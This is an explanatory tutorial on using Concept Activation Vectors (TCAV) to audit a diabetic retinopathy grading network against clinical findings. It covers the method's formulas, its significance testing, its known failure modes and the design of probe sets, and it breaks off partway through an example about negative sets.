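# Concept Activation Vectors for Medical Image Classifiers: Testing Diagnostic Networks Against Clinical Concepts

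## Why explain a diagnostic network in medical concepts?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether an image classifier's output responds to a property that people can name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with everyday examples, such as whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, and applied it to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. In medicine, the property is usually a clinical finding, something a doctor can point to in an image and write down in a report.

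A diagnostic network takes in an image and returns a diagnosis without reasons. Its accuracy doesn't show whether the diagnosis is based on good reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) describes chest X-ray networks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease. A network that relies on chest drains does well on patients who have already been diagnosed and treated, but fails on the others.

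### A network that grades retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The running example is a network that grades retinal photographs from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative retinopathy, in which new vessels grow). Kim and colleagues tested a network of this type.

The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixel values and processes it through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the one before. Early layers respond to simple features like edges, and later layers combine these into more complex patterns. A layer's output is typically a stack of grids, and flattening the stack gives a single list of numbers. For instance, a layer with 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 cells yields 131,072 numbers. This list is the image's activation at that layer. It is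 a vector, a point in a space with 131,072 dimensions, and TCAV looks for a direction in that space that represents a concept such as "microaneurysms" or "haemorrhage".

The last layer produces five raw scores, called logits, one per grade. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them to probabilities. For example, hypothetical logits of −1, 0.5, 2, 0.3 and −2 for grades 0 to 4 would give probabilities of about 3%, 15%, 68%, 12% and 1%, and the network would report grade 2. Explanation methods often work with logits because a grade's probability also depends on the other grades' scores.

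A derivative measures how fast a logit, say the one for grade 2, would change if one number earlier in the network increased slightly. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives for all the numbers at once, and it can be taken with respect to the pixels or the activation at any layer. Basic saliency maps use the gradient with respect to the pixels, while TCAV uses the gradient with respect to a layer's activation.

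### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the output for one image. Writing $h_k(x)$ for the logit of grade $k$ on image $x$, the basic version computes

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

for the pixel at each position $(a,b)$ and colours the pixel accordingly. Grad-CAM, one of the most common variants in radiology, follows the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer (the last one that still keeps a spatial grid), so it marks coarse regions.

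Heatmaps are useful. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (2020) cites a dermatology study in which Winkler and colleagues inspected heatmaps and found that surgical skin markings significantly influenced a network's predictions. But skin markings are an easy case, because anyone can recognize them in the highlighted area.

In a retinal photograph that is often the hard part. Suppose the map lights up over a cluster of small red dots. They might be microaneurysms or they might be small haemorrhages, and the difference can separate grade 1 from grade 2. The map gives a location and leaves the content to the viewer. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the general point that knowing where a network looks may not explain what it sees there. Nor does the usual map show how a region counts. According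 to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (2024), saliency maps do not distinguish pixels that support a class from pixels that contradict it. (The raw derivative does have a sign. The usual display discards it and draws only the magnitude.)

The other limitation is that each map covers a single image. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures, one with a map that is brighter at the ears, and ask how anyone could tell from this how much ears matter to the class "cat". An auditor who wants to know how the network treats grade 2 in general would have to look through many maps and form an impression, and could not choose a finding to ask about. Such impressions are unreliable. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reading saliency maps identified the more important feature only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

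In medical images, saliency maps can even get the location wrong. Aktas and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the brightest point of the map fell inside the expert-marked lesion 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time for two related methods. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 maps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed at the core of the lesion. The paper proposes a rival architecture, so its baseline may not be the best that saliency methods can do, but zero out of 150 is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of baseline.

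A heatmap that highlights the lesion can still mislead. Aktas and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which match what a clinician expects, from faithful ones, which reflect the computation the network performed. They cite a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones and found that several popular saliency methods kept producing similar heatmaps. Such maps mostly trace edges and textures. A heatmap over a haemorrhage may therefore look reassuring because haemorrhages have sharp edges.

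### One image or a whole class, a finished network or a new one

Saliency maps are local explanations. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, define a local explanation as one that identifies the features of a particular image that are important to a network's output, and a global explanation as one that identifies the common characteristics of a whole class. A local explanation might be "This photograph got grade 2 because of this patch." TCAV produces global explanations, such as "Hard exudates push the network towards grade 2." A clinician seeing a patient may care more about the local explanation, but an auditor deciding whether a hospital should use the network needs the global one. However, a statement that is true of most grade 2 photographs can still be false of a particular one.

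Post-hoc methods such as TCAV explain a finished network without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the network, as in concept bottleneck models, which predict named findings first and then predict the diagnosis from those findings. Aktas and colleagues see a strong argument for preferring a network that is interpretable by design wherever it performs comparably. Kim and colleagues argue that rebuilding is costly for anyone who already has a high-performance model. An outside auditor also usually has no say in the network's design.

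An interpretable network does not necessarily name the medical findings it relies on. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) presents a retinopathy network that outputs a map of its evidence, from which software cuts out the suspicious regions. These regions typically contain lesions such as microaneurysms, haemorrhages or drusen, but a person has to identify them. Correct identification matters because doctors mostly associate drusen with ageing, but these yellowish deposits are easy to confuse with the hard exudates of diabetes.

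### The findings and their grades

Poeta and colleagues quote a definition of "concept" that includes colours, objects and even ideas, so a researcher working with images of zebras and fire engines has to guess which concepts to test. For retinopathy, ophthalmologists have already agreed on a list of signs to look for. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) describes an April 2002 workshop at which 30 specialists agreed on a simplified severity scale, because most physicians found the research standard too complicated to use. The scale ties each grade to lesions that a trained person can recognise.

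The ICDR scale also affects the networks directly, because graders use it to produce the labels. The network in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* has five output levels, which are defined as they are in the scale. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) compares the same grades with the Scottish and English ones. The table lists the main findings, plus laser scars because Kim and colleagues used them as a concept.

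| Finding | What it is | Place on the international scale |
|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysm | Small bulge in the wall of a capillary, visible as a red dot | Grade 1 (mild) if there is nothing else |
| Dot or blot haemorrhage | Blood that has leaked into the retina | Grade 2 (moderate); grade 3 (severe) if there are more than 20 in each of the four quadrants |
| Hard exudate | Lipid deposit from leaking vessels | Grade 2 |
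| Cotton wool spot | Pale, soft-edged patch where small vessels have closed | Grade 2 |
| Venous beading | Veins that widen and narrow like a string of beads | Grade 3 if definite in two or more quadrants |
| Intraretinal microvascular abnormality (IRMA) | Abnormal small vessels within the retina | Grade 3 if prominent in one or more quadrants |
| Neovascularisation | Growth of new vessels | Grade 4 (proliferative) |
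| Vitreous or preretinal haemorrhage | Bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, or just in front of the retina | Grade 4 |
| Panretinal laser scars | Marks of laser treatment across the retina | None: a trace of treatment |

Any one of the three grade 3 criteria is enough for that grade if the eye shows no sign of grade 4. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* counts grade 2 and above as referable, so a network that mistakes microaneurysms for haemorrhages sends people to a specialist unnecessarily. IRMA and venous beading are on the scale because, according to the AAO, they best predict progression to the proliferative stage.

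The grades match the concepts less closely than they appear to in the table. Grade 1 means microaneurysms *only*, so a network that follows the scale should count a haemorrhage against grade 1, and an auditor has to test for that as well as for the presence of microaneurysms. Grades 2 and 3 can differ in the number and spread of findings, which a yes-or-no concept like "haemorrhage" cannot capture. The findings also occur together. AAO's *Diabetic Retinopathy PPP* (2022), a guideline for ophthalmologists, describes untreated disease as progressing in an orderly fashion from mild to severe, so most eyes with venous beading should also have microaneurysms. Photographs that show a single advanced finding by itself are probably rare.

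The right answer also depends on which grading rules produced the labels. Under the Scottish protocol in Cleland's comparison, an eye with microaneurysms and a few haemorrhages can still have the lowest grade of retinopathy, whereas the international scale grades it as moderate. A network trained on Scottish labels should therefore treat haemorrhages differently from one trained on international labels, and an auditor who does not know which labels the developers used could report a fault where there is none.

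Kim and colleagues list laser scars among the diagnostic concepts, although the scars result from treatment, much like the chest drains in the pneumothorax example. They go with advanced disease because the guideline recommends considering panretinal laser treatment once an eye reaches the severe stage. Scars are therefore useful history in a clinic that follows treated patients, but a network can seldom use what it has learned about them in a screening programme for people who have not yet been treated.

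The vocabulary is also incomplete, and concept testing can only cover findings that somebody has thought to name. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* mentions work by Poplin and colleagues in which networks predicted a person's age and sex from retinal images, so these images contain information that the grading rules leave out. The rules may change, too. *Diabetic Retinal Disease Cure Accelerator* (2026) describes a June 2025 workshop where more than 100 experts discussed the limitations of current staging and the importance of early markers such as loss of blood flow in the retina.

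### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor who asks "Does the network use microaneurysms?" could mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

To test whether a network encodes a finding such as microaneurysms, one can train a simple linear classifier to detect the finding from the activations at some layer, then measure its accuracy on held-out images. Kim and colleagues did this layer by layer for colours, objects and other concepts. High accuracy means that the information is present, but it may have no bearing on the grade. For example, a retinopathy network's activations could easily contain traces of the patient's age that its later layers do not use.

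TCAV tests whether the network's output is sensitive to a finding. For every image in a class, it calculates whether the logit for grade 1 would rise or fall if the activation shifted very slightly in the direction that represents microaneurysms. The shift is made inside the network, and the resulting activation need not correspond to any photograph a camera could take.

Another question is whether the diagnosis depends on the finding, meaning that it would change if the finding were absent. This is probably the question most people have in mind. Its answer can differ from the answer to the previous question even in a network that works perfectly. An eye with heavy haemorrhages in all four quadrants is grade 3 with or without microaneurysms, so the network may respond to microaneurysms and still correctly return the same grade when they are gone. To test for dependence, the auditor has to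 remove the feature. Kim and colleagues could do this in an artificial setting, where they trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them and then tested the networks on photographs without captions. Nobody can photograph the same eye without its microaneurysms, so the auditor has to edit them out of the picture and then show that the network responded to their absence and not to some trace of the editing.

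## How does TCAV turn example images into a score?

A TCAV score is specific to one concept, one class and one layer of a network. For example, an auditor might compute the score of "haemorrhage" for grade 2 at one layer of the retinopathy network. Kim and colleagues' procedure requires images from the class and a probe set, which defines the concept with images that show it and images that lack it.

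### From a probe set to a direction

The auditor first chooses a layer, because a CAV is defined only in the activation space of one layer. Kim and colleagues computed CAVs at every layer of GoogLeNet and at the last three layers of Inception V3, two networks that classify everyday photographs. Covering every layer of a large network takes a lot of computing, so researchers usually pick a few. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, prefer layers near the end, because early activations may hold a lot of information irrelevant to the output and later layers can represent more complex concepts. The very last layers are unsuitable, though, because a single CAV's score there can only be 0 or 1.

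The user next assembles a probe set of positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which are random images in the original version. Neither has to come from the network's training data, and the network doesn't need to have been trained on labels for the concept. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, which fits earlier evidence that the network's representation of a dumbbell included an arm. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, Li advises using more than 50 images per set.

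The auditor runs the whole probe set through the network, records the activation of each image at the chosen layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot a + b$ of the numbers in an activation $a$ and answers "yes" if the sum is above zero. The activations for which the sum is exactly zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in 131,072. The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary (mathematicians call it the normal) and points to the side of the positive examples. Scaled to length 1, it is the CAV:

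$$v_C^l = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

$C$ stands for the concept and $l$ for the layer. If a layer had only two numbers and the classifier's weights were (4, 3), the weight vector would have length 5 and the CAV would be (0.8, 0.6). The constant $b$ shifts the boundary without turning it, so it doesn't affect the CAV.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide margin on both sides of the boundary. Logistic regression is the usual alternative. Researchers call the result of either method a filter CAV because it comes from the classifier's weights. A pattern CAV is instead the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples.

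With 131,072 numbers per image and perhaps a hundred images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples it was fitted to, even if their labels are random. Perfect accuracy on those examples therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned the concept, and the auditor has to test it on other images. Kim and colleagues held out a test set one third the size of the training set. In their main experiments, Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on CAVs whose classifiers got at least 90% of held-out images right.

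### From a direction to a score

The network now splits into two parts at the chosen layer. The first part, $f_l$, turns an image $x$ into its activation $f_l(x)$. The second part, $h_{l,k}$, turns that activation into the logit for class $k$. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on image $x$ as

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

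The fraction is the change in the logit when the activation moves a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along the CAV, divided by that distance. This is a directional derivative. The expression on the right gives the same value without moving the activation. It multiplies the gradient of the logit by the CAV, number by number, and adds up the products. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a step of 0.001 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.0008.

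Li explains the sign of the sensitivity geometrically. The gradient points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. The sensitivity is positive if the angle between the CAV and the gradient is less than 90 degrees, and negative if it is more.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

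$X_k$ contains the images whose label is $k$, so a photograph that doctors graded 2 and the network graded 1 still counts towards the score for grade 2.

A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class logit for nearly every image, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the logit for nearly every image. A concept that scores near 0 is therefore evidence against the class, rather than unimportant. For example, a retinopathy network that follows the international scale should give "haemorrhage" a score close to 0 for grade 1, since a haemorrhage rules that grade out. A score around 0.5 can mean either that the concept is irrelevant and the sign of its effect varies by chance, or that it matters a great deal but raises the logit in half of the patients and lowers it in the others.

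The formula also uses only one logit at a time, and a grade's probability can fall even when its logit rises. The earlier hypothetical photograph had probabilities of about 68% for grade 2 and 12% for grade 3. Suppose its sensitivity to venous beading is 0.2 for grade 2, 2 for grade 3, and zero for the rest. The photograph counts as positive for grade 2, but a small step along the CAV lowers the probability of grade 2 because the grade 3 logit rises much faster. On a severity scale, a finding often moves an eye from one grade to the next, so an auditor should also compute the scores of neighbouring grades on the same photographs.

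### A worked example

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and the class contains five images. The gradient for the first image is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

| Image | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity | Positive? | Sensitivity with all gradients divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes | 0.008 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.6 | yes | 0.006 |
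| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | yes | 0.002 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | no | −0.002 |
| 5 | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | no | −0.002 |
| Result | | mean 0.24 | score 3/5 = 0.6 | mean 0.0024, score 0.6 |

Dividing the gradients by 100 makes the logit a hundred times less responsive to the concept, but the score stays at 0.6. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as an average of yes-or-no votes. Image 1, with a sensitivity of 0.8, therefore counts the same as image 3, with 0.2. Zero and negative sensitivities both count as "no".

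Kim and colleagues wrote that one could use a different measure that takes the magnitude of each sensitivity into account. One reason to use only the sign is that the magnitude depends partly on the arbitrary scale of a layer's activations. If a developer doubled every activation in a layer and halved the weights that follow, the network would give the same diagnoses, but every sensitivity at that layer would be half as large, with its sign unchanged.

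Still, the loss of information can matter in practice. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained a network on skin images with shuffled melanoma labels, so there was nothing to learn. Its logits had a standard deviation of 0.12 across images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for real melanoma classifiers. Yet its largest TCAV effect was 83% as large as the median for the real ones. This is only one network, but it resembles the last column of the table, where the output hardly changes and the votes look much the same.

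Some software also reports a magnitude score. *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation for the PyTorch toolkit Captum, defines it as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. In the example this is 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. This score gives image 1 more weight than image 3, but it is a ratio, so the division by 100 would not change it either.

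Schnoor and colleagues replace the vote with a graded contribution from each image, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. A strongly positive sensitivity counts as almost 1, a strongly negative one as almost 0, and one near zero as about half. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the five images would score 0.59, and after the division by 100 they would score 0.50, the value for no consistent influence. The score therefore depends on both the units of $S$ and the choice of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the curve approaches a hard step and the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

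### Where the score can only be 0 or 1

The gradients in the table differ between images because most of a network is non-linear. The most common non-linear operation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the part of the network after the chosen layer computes

$$h(a) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - 1)$$

For an image with activation (3, 0), only the first ReLU lets a small change through, so the gradient is (2, 0) and the sensitivity along (0.8, 0.6) is 1.6. For an image with activation (0, 3), only the second ReLU does, so the gradient is (0, −1) and the sensitivity is −0.6. The sensitivities have opposite signs because a different ReLU is active for each image.

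Now suppose only linear operations remain between the layer and the logit. Together they amount to one weighted sum plus a constant:

$$h_{l,k}(a) = u_k \cdot a + b_k, \qquad \nabla h_{l,k}(a) = u_k, \qquad S_{C,k,l}(x) = u_k \cdot v_C^l$$

The last expression does not depend on the image. Every image has the gradient $u_k$ and therefore the same sensitivity, so the score can only be 0 or 1. With $u_k$ = (1, −1), the sensitivity is 0.2 for every image and the score is 1. With $u_k$ = (0.5, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2 and the score is 0. Replacing the class's images with unrelated ones would not change the score.

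Many diagnostic networks have such a layer. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove the result as a theorem in *E-TCAV* and note that it usually applies at the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common families of image networks. Average pooling reduces each grid to its mean, which is a linear operation, so the problem also affects the layer before it. If that layer has 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 cells and the network only averages them and takes weighted sums, the problem affects all 131,072 numbers. Nicolson and colleagues left out the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-50 for this reason and recommend against using TCAV at any layer followed only by linear operations.

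The problem is easy to miss in published results because researchers usually average the scores of many CAVs. If 350 out of 500 CAVs have a positive product with $u_k$, the average score is 0.7. This is only the share of CAVs that happened to fall on the positive side, but a reader would take it to mean that the concept raises the logit for 70% of the images. All-or-nothing scores are also common. When Rahman and colleagues ran Captum with its default settings on skin-lesion classifiers, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. A score can also be 0 or 1 at an earlier layer if the concept really does affect all the images the same way, so the auditor has to check the architecture to tell the two cases apart.

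Nicolson and colleagues see a reason to avoid this layer, but Aslam and colleagues propose using it as a stand-in for the layers shortly before it, because multiplying two vectors once takes far less computation than computing a gradient for every image. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their scores, and report that it mostly stays above 0.75 up to four layers back, provided that the CAVs are of the pattern type. That may be good enough for scanning a long list of concepts. It is coarse for an audit, because an agreement of 0.75 allows an average difference of 0.25 per concept, and the shortcut cannot give the share of patients for whom a finding raises the logit.

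Another solution is to use the sensitivity itself instead of the fraction of images for which it is positive. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) point out that if the layers after the chosen one are linear, one can compute the directional derivative without any images. They rank concepts by its value, so the concepts don't all tie at 0 or 1, and apply the approach to a chest X-ray network.

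### The original significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure as a safeguard, typically 500 times. Each run uses the same positive examples with a new batch of random negatives, and produces its own CAV and score.

A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of these scores with 0.5. The choice of 0.5 follows from a symmetry. Reversing a vector flips the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2 (leaving aside exact zeros), and a direction picked at random is as likely to point one way as the other. Scores of random directions should therefore average 0.5. The test statistic is

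$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{R}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ the number of runs. Ten runs with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give $t \approx 6.3$. If the true mean were 0.5, a value this extreme would come up about once in 10,000 tries. "Two-sided" means that low scores count as well as high ones, so a finding that consistently speaks against a grade can pass.

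Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They count two hypotheses, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. An audit needs a much larger correction. Testing nine retinal findings against five grades takes 45 tests at a single layer. At a threshold of 0.05, about two of those tests would come out significant on average even if the network used none of the findings. The corrected threshold is 0.05 / 45, or about 0.001.

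The test caught at least one misleading result. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

Most researchers now use a different version of the significance test. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained with one random set as the positive examples and another as the negatives. They use Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, with a threshold of 0.01. Li recommends at least 10 random sets. The random CAVs replace the assumed 0.5 with a measured baseline, which Nicolson and colleagues found to be very close to 0.5 in many cases. In either version, a significant result only means that the mean score differs from the baseline. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, even a mean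 of 0.52 would be significant.

### Comparing two findings with each other

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, and microaneurysms and small haemorrhages are probably a medical example. To tell two such concepts apart, the auditor can replace the random negatives with images of the other concept. The classifier then separates microaneurysms from haemorrhages, and the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary is called a relative CAV. Moving an activation along this vector makes it more like the activations for photographs with microaneurysms and less like those for haemorrhages. With more than two concepts, the negatives for each one are the examples of all the others. Kim and colleagues used dotted and meshed textures as the negatives for stripes.

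A relative score measures a concept's effect only in comparison with other concepts. Suppose the relative CAV is one concept's vector minus the other's, and that for some image the sensitivity of the grade 0 logit is −0.1 for microaneurysms and −0.5 for haemorrhages. The sensitivity along the difference is −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4. Because this is positive, the image counts in favour of microaneurysms, even though both findings lower the logit and microaneurysms only lower it less. Many of the results in the original paper, including those for the retinal findings, are relative scores, so they depend on which other findings were in the comparison.

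### The caption experiment

Checking whether the scores are right requires a network whose use of a concept is already known. Kim and colleagues trained four such networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, so that each network could learn the class from the picture, the caption, or both. Each network was trained with a different level of caption noise. At 0% noise, a cab always had the word "cab" on it. At 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead.

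They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy should drop if a network had relied on the captions and stay the same if it had relied on the pictures. For the TCAV scores, they made an image CAV from pictures of the class and a caption CAV from captioned pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

For cabs, accuracy on uncaptioned pictures indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, regardless of caption noise, and the score of the image concept was also high. Cucumbers were more informative because the networks differed. Those trained with less reliable captions were more accurate on uncaptioned pictures and had higher scores for the image concept.

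This is decent evidence that TCAV can detect a difference between networks, but it isn't a full validation, because accuracy without captions only shows whether the picture is enough for the network to classify the image. A network that could use either the picture or the caption would still be accurate without captions, yet respond strongly to them. Captions are also about the easiest concept to test because they are large, always in the same style, and added or left out as the experimenter chooses, whereas microaneurysms are tiny and come with other lesions.

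Kim and colleagues used the same networks in the saliency map study, where people identified the more important concept 52% of the time. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two types of saliency map. Each participant worked with one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, participants saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on a 10-point scale, and their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

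In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the picture and the caption or picked the wrong one. They were very confident about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Whenever one type of map conveyed the correct answer, the other did not, so a user would have to know in advance which type to trust. The study didn't show anyone TCAV scores, so it has no comparable percentage for people who read them.

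Later experiments with known answers have gone less well for TCAV. *Cause and Effect* (2021) repeated the caption idea with cats and dogs, but deliberately made the concept and the class inconsistent. The directional derivatives were positive for every image, which would give a score of 1. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, and found that noise in filter CAVs could make a wing appear to count against the correct class, while pattern CAVs gave the correct sign. Both papers argue for their own alternatives, but even one clear failure on a test with a known answer is still informative.

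Rahman and colleagues ran a medical counterpart in 2026. They trained 16 control networks, each to detect one of four skin findings that dermatologists look for in suspected melanoma, and checked whether TCAV could identify the finding each network had learned. TCAV passed if the right finding had the highest mean score and differed significantly from random CAVs in at least 6 of 8 settings. It passed for 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 networks but for none of the four vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The same labelling network supplied the labels for the concept examples and the control networks, which should have made the right answers easier to find.

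## How is a clinical finding defined as a concept?

In TCAV, a clinical finding such as haemorrhage is defined only by the images in the probe set, so whoever chooses those images decides what the score measures. Two auditors who both test "haemorrhage" with different images may be testing different things.

A probe set can represent a finding if experts agree on which images show it, the finding is visible in the image the network receives, the examples resemble the network's normal inputs, and "present" or "absent" describes the finding well enough. Clinical findings often fail at least one of these conditions, which a concept like zebra stripes meets easily.

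### Who decides that the finding is there

For most findings, specialists have to provide the labels. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) note in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* that medical findings tend to be subtle and that experts may have to outline them pixel by pixel, which is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to extract labels from radiologists' reports with software, as was done for the chest X-ray networks that Nicolson and colleagues trained, but a finding that the radiologist saw and didn't write down may then count as absent.

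Experts also disagree with each other. Salahuddin and colleagues mention that studies have found "sometimes considerable inter-observer variability" in clinical imaging tasks, but this says little about any particular finding. To measure agreement on one finding, an auditor can have two graders label the same photographs independently and compute Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

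Here $p_o$ is the share of photographs on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders look for microaneurysms in 100 photographs. Each finds some in 30 photographs, with 20 in common, and both find none in 60. They agree on 80%, but two people who said "yes" at random 30% of the time would agree on 58%, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A third of each grader's positive examples would be missing from the other's probe set.

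For a pattern CAV, one can work out what wrong labels do to the vector. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation of images that really show the finding and $\mu_0$ the mean for images that don't. If a fraction $e_1$ of the positive examples and a fraction $e_0$ of the negative examples have the wrong label, and the mistakes are random, the difference between the two means becomes

$$(1 - e_1 - e_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

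If 20% of the labels in one group of images and 10% in the other are wrong at random, the difference between the groups' average activations shrinks to 70% of its length but keeps its direction. TCAV uses only the direction, so random labeling mistakes are fairly harmless if the probe set is large enough to average out chance differences between images.

Graders probably don't make mistakes at random, since they mix up findings that look alike. If a fifth of the "microaneurysm" examples are small haemorrhages, the vector mixes the two findings, and collecting more images with the same graders won't change that. An auditor with labels from two graders can at least compute the score separately from each set. If the scores differ, the graders' disagreement affects the result.

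Graders also need to judge the image at the resolution the network receives. Nicolson and colleagues shrank their chest X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels. If a retinal photograph 2,000 pixels wide were shrunk to a width of 256, a microaneurysm 10 pixels wide would end up little more than one pixel wide. A specialist looking at the original could label it correctly while the network had almost nothing to respond to. A low or unstable score for microaneurysms would then reflect the resizing more than what the network learned.

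### Whole images, crops and pasted lesions

A positive example can be a whole photograph or just the lesion. A whole photograph looks like the network's usual input, but it also shows anything else wrong with the eye. Haemorrhages usually come with microaneurysms, so most photographs in a haemorrhage set also show microaneurysms. Such overlap is a common cause of entanglement, in which one concept's vector carries information about another.

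Cropping to the lesion removes most of the other findings, but it also removes the surrounding vessels, and a haemorrhage that fills the frame is many times larger than any in the network's training images. Blacking out everything except the lesion preserves its size and position, but the result also looks unlike a normal photograph, so it is useful to compare masked and full retinal images.

Corbetta and colleagues solve the problem by pasting patches into photographs of healthy eyes. To make a positive example, they paste in lesions that an expert has outlined in another photograph, and repeat this $N$ times. To make a negative example, they paste in healthy tissue from the corresponding place in a different healthy eye. Both kinds of image contain cut edges, so a classifier cannot use them to tell the two apart. A larger $N$ gives a stronger signal but makes the image more artificial.

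Images made by pasting outlined lesions onto photographs of healthy eyes were developed to steer a retinopathy network during training, but an auditor could use them too. A few outlined lesions yield many examples, and the images can show haemorrhages without any other finding. However, the auditor has to assume that the network processes a pasted haemorrhage the same way as a real one. The pasted patch may also carry the colour and lighting of its original photograph. If the diseased and healthy eyes were photographed in different clinics, the positive and negative examples still differ in more than the lesion.

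The same problem arises with ordinary photographs. Suppose all the haemorrhage examples come from a hospital and all the negatives from a screening programme with another camera. A linear classifier could separate them by background colour alone. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that gradient-based explanations are sensitive to differences in scanner, stain and institution, and TCAV also depends on gradients. The simplest precaution is to have each camera supply the same share of the positives as of the negatives. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's then cancels the cameras' average contribution.

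### One finding, four sets of negatives

The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, because a CAV describes the difference between the two sets. In a simplified example, a layer has only three numbers. The first is 1 for retinal photographs and 0 for other pictures, the second is 1 if the picture shows microaneurysms, and the third is 1 if it shows haemorrhages. (The numbers in real layers don't match features this neatly.) The positive examples are photographs with haemorrhages, 90% of which also show microaneurysms, so their mean activation is (1, 0.9, 1).

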